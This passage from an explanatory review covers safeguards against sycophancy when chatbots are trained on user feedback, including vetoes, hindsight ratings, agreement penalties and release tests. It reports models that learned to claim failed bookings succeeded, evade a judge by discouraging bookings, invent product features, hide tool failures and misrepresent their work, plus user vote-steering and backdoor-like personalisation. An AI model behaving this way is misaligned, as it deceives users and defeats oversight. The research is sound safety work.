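Leaving user feedback out of training therefore won't give a developer a model free of sycophancy. Some sycophancy doesn't depend on further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models.

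Researchers could use an open model to test the effect of live feedback directly. They could release the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3, train it for several rounds on its own users' reactions, and run the same benchmarks after each round.

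## Tests of safeguards

The simplest protection against misleading user feedback is to give it less weight in training. Han and colleagues compared several weights on hearts at Meta and found this an effective way to avoid excessive tuning. If user feedback is the only reward, cutting its weight has the same effect as tuning less strongly. In the earlier example with three possible answers, cutting the weight to 0.3 at λ = 10 would give the same policy as full weight at λ = 3, raising accuracy from 39% to 79%. But a developer needs a separate measure of accuracy to find the right weight, and a lower weight also reduces the influence of true complaints.

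### Thresholds instead of weights

For future work, Han and colleagues also suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two rewards together. They expect this to allow a goodbye when a user is ready to leave, but not repeated goodbyes.

A weighted sum lets a gain on one reward offset a loss on the other. In an invented example, a useful answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for hearts, while a premature goodbye scores 0.3 and 0.9. If the total is helpfulness plus w times hearts, the goodbye scores higher once w exceeds 0.83. If hearts count only when helpfulness is at least 0.6, the goodbye's total stays at 0.3 however large w is.

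A threshold doesn't help against a bad answer that passes it. For example, a flattering answer that scores 0.65 for helpfulness and 1.0 for hearts would beat the useful answer once w exceeded 0.21. The protection therefore depends on how well the independent measure identifies bad answers, and Meta's helpfulness score doesn't measure accuracy.

A developer could instead require a minimum average helpfulness across all answers. This is closer to a weighted sum, because very helpful answers can make up for unhelpful ones. In effect, training finds the weight at which the average just meets the minimum, so the developer doesn't have to guess it.

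### A model that vetoes bad examples

Williams and colleagues tested something close to a threshold in their simulations. They had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto harmful ones, so that a thumbs-up counted only if the conversation passed. They tried four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour
- a longer set of written principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2
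- the general instruction again, but with vetoed conversations kept as examples of what not to do

The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. Scoring harm on a scale and training against the vetoed examples each had advantages, but these advantages didn't accumulate when the researchers combined the two methods.

In the booking setting, the veto stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. This fault is harder to notice, because a customer with a false confirmation will eventually discover the problem, while one who has decided against the trip may never learn that the booking tool failed.

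Williams and colleagues were surprised by how poorly the vetoes worked, and examined which examples remained in the training data. In the therapy and political settings, the judge had removed much of the harmful behaviour, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that the judge had passed. In the booking and risky-advice settings, the judge missed much of the misconduct.

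The borderline cases point to a general weakness of vetoes and thresholds. Training still moves the model towards whichever answers users rate highest among those the judge permits. A better judge would leave less room for this, and a current model would probably catch more than GPT-4o-mini, which was small even in 2024.

### Mixing in safety data

Williams and colleagues also tried to preserve the model's earlier safety training by adding examples from two public datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU SafeRLHF. Both contain pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, which the researchers treated as thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples. Even when this data made up as much as 75% of the training examples, it did little to prevent harmful behaviour.

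Adding the examples did, however, improve the models' scores on the standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the therapy chatbot was getting safer, although it still encouraged users' harmful impulses. One likely explanation is that the added examples resembled the test questions more than they resembled the conversations with suggestible users. The model could then learn to behave well on the tests while still behaving badly with those users.

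### Filtering by outcome or by scope

If a booking system records whether each booking succeeded, a developer can discard every thumbs-up that followed a failed booking without relying on a judge's opinion. Su and colleagues used this kind of filter on callers' ratings.

An outcome filter works only where someone has recorded the outcome, which excludes most conversations with a chatbot. It can also miss faults that the record doesn't cover. For example, an assistant that talked a customer out of a trip before trying the booking tool would leave no failed booking. Where a good record exists, a developer could train on it directly and use customers' ratings only for other matters, such as whether the conversation was tedious.

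Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered complaints by scope, which requires no record. They kept the 47.9% of real complaints that a model judged to apply to everyone asking the same question. A human reviewer checked 165 of the model's verdicts, agreeing with 86.1%, disagreeing with 7.3%, and lacking the subject knowledge to judge the rest. The reviewer therefore agreed with about 92% of the verdicts they could judge.

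This filter should stop one user's request for a vegan recipe from changing the recipes other users get. But a complaint can apply to everyone and still be false. "The answer should be Sydney" is a claim about Australia, not the user, so a filter that accepted it as true would also apply it to everyone. The filter would reject the complaint only if the model recognised the error and kept its own answer. The reviewer's agreement doesn't measure how often that happens, because the check wasn't limited to false complaints.

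The researchers didn't compare models trained with and without the filter, so its effect on a trained model's accuracy is unknown.

Filters also have to handle feedback from users who deliberately steer a system. Williams and colleagues point out that some users may give feedback to make a system behave badly, and *LLM Hypnosis* showed experimentally that votes alone can teach a model a false fact. Such users can make a complaint sound general and well informed.

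Han and colleagues tried to filter out the data that led their reward model to penalise valid refusals. They used a small safety classifier to remove examples, but this reduced the bias only marginally. They kept the data, including feedback from hostile users, and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

### Style for one user, facts for everyone

Feedback that fails the scope filter may still be useful to the person who gave it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest using it for personalisation, and Han and colleagues concluded that their model of hearts was probably useful only for tone or style. Together, these suggestions point to a system in which a user's feedback changes how the system talks to that user, while the facts come from sources that no single user controls. For example, when asked for the capital of Australia, the system would leave out the city's history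 for someone who likes short answers, but it would still answer "Canberra" to someone who insists on Sydney.

Many requests affect both the style and the content of an answer. If a user asks a chatbot to stop hedging, its answer about a drug dose may no longer show how uncertain it is. A request for shorter answers can lead the chatbot to drop a warning, and a request for more encouragement can become a request for a better opinion of the user's business plan. A developer could write rules for such cases, for example that a style preference may never remove a safety warning, but the rules would need their own tests.

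The line is also hard to draw inside a model. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to have a warmer manner, and the models made more factual errors. OpenAI's reward for a "Nerdy" personality affected answers given without that personality. Storing a preference as a written note doesn't change the shared parameters, but the note can still affect the facts in an answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a user's profile increased inappropriate agreement. OpenAI has also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

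If one user teaches a personalised system something false, no other user receives it. But personalisation can also hide the damage from testers. Williams and colleagues compare harmful personalisation to a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that a model shows only when a particular cue is present. Here the cue would be the user's profile, so a test with a blank profile would miss the behaviour. They expect the problem to get worse if developers train separate parameters for each user.

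Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that chatbots should offer a mode designed for people's long-term well-being. Users would choose in advance whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would have to explain its disagreements briefly, and the user could overrule it. This choice has an advantage over a thumbs-up because users make it before seeing an answer that flatters them. But users who chose the coach might still rate its criticism poorly, so the developer would need to avoid training the coach on those ratings.

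### Ratings after the consequences

People often rate an answer before they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens if raters learn the outcome first. (This is different from the hindsight policy in self-distillation, which sees only the user's next message.)

Their main experiment was a simulated shop. The chatbot could see a table of the prices and eight features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and decided whether to buy. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, compared pairs of conversations and judged which service was better. It made this judgment right after the buying decision in one version of the experiment, and after learning whether the product met the requirement in the other. Each version produced 10,000 comparisons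 for training.

The researchers scored each purchase separately from the customer's satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price that would have met the requirement, divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable set cost $800 would score 0.8.

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the purchase score fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When raters learned the outcome before rating, satisfaction and the purchase score both rose. Simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice gave similar results.

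Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people in the shopping task. Participants chose questions from a short menu, read replies the chatbots had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated their satisfaction twice, before and after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
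|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that asked for ratings at the end of the chat would have found no meaningful difference between the chatbots, since a gap of 0.05 is well within chance for groups of about 100. The honest chatbot also made ratings more informative, because immediate satisfaction correlated with the purchase score among its customers but not detectably among the other chatbot's.

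Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. On TrustLLM, a set of tests unrelated to shopping, the original Llama-3-8B model scored 0.44 for avoiding false statements. It scored 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on ratings given in hindsight. The effect on sycophancy, where a lower score is better, was smaller. The score rose from 0.685 to 0.700 with immediate ratings and fell to 0.667 with hindsight ratings.

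Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and exposing people to bad ones would be unethical, so Liang and colleagues propose simulating them. They argue on theoretical grounds that the simulator should not see what the chatbot told the user. A rater who has to guess the outcome relies partly on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can get a better rating by exaggerating. Exaggeration can't change an outcome simulated without those claims, even if the simulator makes mistakes.

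Basing ratings on predicted outcomes removes one incentive to deceive, but the predictions still need to be accurate. If a simulator wrongly predicted that a traveller would find Australia's parliament in Sydney, ratings based on that prediction would favour the wrong answer. In the shop test, the researchers avoided this problem because they had a table of every product's features. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is also harder to apply to a decision that plays out in many stages.

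Real follow-up is also difficult. Anderson and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later helped with the problem that prompted it. Outcomes may take weeks to appear, and it is hard to tell which of many replies contributed to them. Some errors also have no consequences that the user would notice. In Anthropic's study of Claude's conversations, people who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average.

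### A penalty for agreement

A developer can also reduce the reward for agreeing with a false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives how large the reduction should be. It starts from a constraint that tuning must not make the policy agree with a user's false belief more often than the starting policy did. Among all the policies that meet this constraint, it finds the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary tuning would produce. The solution is to subtract a penalty c from the reward of every agreeing answer:

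c = max{ 0, (1/λ) · log( M_agree / M_other ) }

As before, λ is the strength of tuning and r is the reward. M_agree is the average of exp(λr) over the agreeing answers that the starting policy might give, and M_other is the same average over all its other answers. If the penalty would be negative, tuning already reduces agreement and no correction is needed.

In the example with three answers, suppose that only the flattering wrong answer counts as agreement. Without a penalty, tuning at λ = 10 raised its probability from 5% to 61%. The formula gives a penalty of 0.34, which lowers that answer's reward from 1.0 to 0.66, just below the correct answer's 0.7. Its probability then stays at 5%. Tuning still removes the curt wrong answers, so accuracy rises to 95% instead of falling to 39%.

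Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computing, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all of them. The single penalty keeps agreement with false beliefs from rising on average, but agreement can still rise on some prompts. Neither version removes sycophancy that the starting policy already had, which may be considerable after supervised fine-tuning.

The penalty should apply only where the user is wrong, or the model would learn to contradict users who are right. The developer therefore has to know which beliefs are false. This is possible for training questions with known answers, and the developer can hope that the model behaves the same way on other questions.

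Training against agreement also requires a detector, such as a language model acting as judge or a small classifier that reads the policy's activations. Agreement can be hard to recognise when an answer endorses a belief only by omission. Training against an imperfect detector could teach the policy to agree in ways that the detector misses, much as the booking assistant got around the veto.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* presents the penalty as a theoretical result. It cites a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection. The experiment supports the idea of penalizing agreement, but it does not show whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of tuning than a cruder one.

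### Tests that can block a release

All these safeguards can fail unnoticed, so developers also need to test the finished model. In 2025, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, hallucination, deception and unreliability, and to let these problems block a release. Until then, the company had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch.

The promise applies even when the only evidence is a proxy measurement or testers' judgement. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models early and publish known limitations with each incremental update to ChatGPT.

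Developers report safety tests in documents called system cards. OpenAI reported significant progress in reducing sycophancy in its system card for GPT-5. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has no heading for sycophancy in the contents list, but it covers several related faults. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about emotional reliance on the chatbot, 95.3% of messages from the family's main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 91.5% for the earlier GPT-5.5.

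The card also describes a way to use feedback without rewarding whatever users like. OpenAI collected conversations in which users had reported factual errors, then checked whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the reported one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones significantly less often. Developers can use complaints this way to find possible errors without relying on users for the right answer. But the count of repeated errors is accurate only if the users' reports were correct, so someone needs to check them. Otherwise, if a user had wrongly rejected "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, a model that gave the same answer could be counted as repeating an error.

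Another method may be better at finding faults that appear only with certain users. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model write a new final reply, and labels the result automatically. The replies respond to real users' messages, including cues that a standard test would leave out. The method predicted 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% less misrepresentation of completed work for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5.

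These forecasts are rough. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way, its estimates of misconduct rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Comparing two simulations should cancel some of that error. The labels are also a weakness, because Williams and colleagues found that language models recognised open encouragement of harm but could miss subtle steering.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests required before staff could use the model widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced them because of the model's cybersecurity abilities, not as a direct result of the promise about sycophancy. The card also reports tests of whether the model deceives users. In one, the model gets a task that normally requires a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to report this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra and misrepresented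 its work on coding tasks four times as often.

The search test checks for much the same fault that the simulated booking assistant learned. Checking whether a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects requires a different test. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in a test doesn't show that a model will behave reliably elsewhere. The safety-data experiment gives another reason for caution, because the training improved the test scores without removing the harm.

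The table compares the safeguards by the source of the misleading feedback. "Partly" means that a safeguard reduces the problem or works only under certain conditions.

| Safeguard | Facts users can't check | Taste for agreement | Ratings given too early | Deliberate steering by users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower weight on feedback | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Also weakens true complaints |
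| Quality threshold or veto | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Misses subtle faults |
| Added safety data | Little | Little | Little | Untested | Can improve test scores without removing harm |
| Check against a recorded outcome | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Few conversations have a record |
| Keep only feedback that applies to everyone | No | No | No | No | Judges scope, not truth |
| Let feedback set only one user's style | Partly | No | No | Partly | Style can affect facts |
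| Ratings after the outcome | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Needs accurate outcomes |
| Penalty for agreement | No | Partly | No | No | Needs to know which beliefs are false |
| Tests before release | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Finds only what the tests cover |
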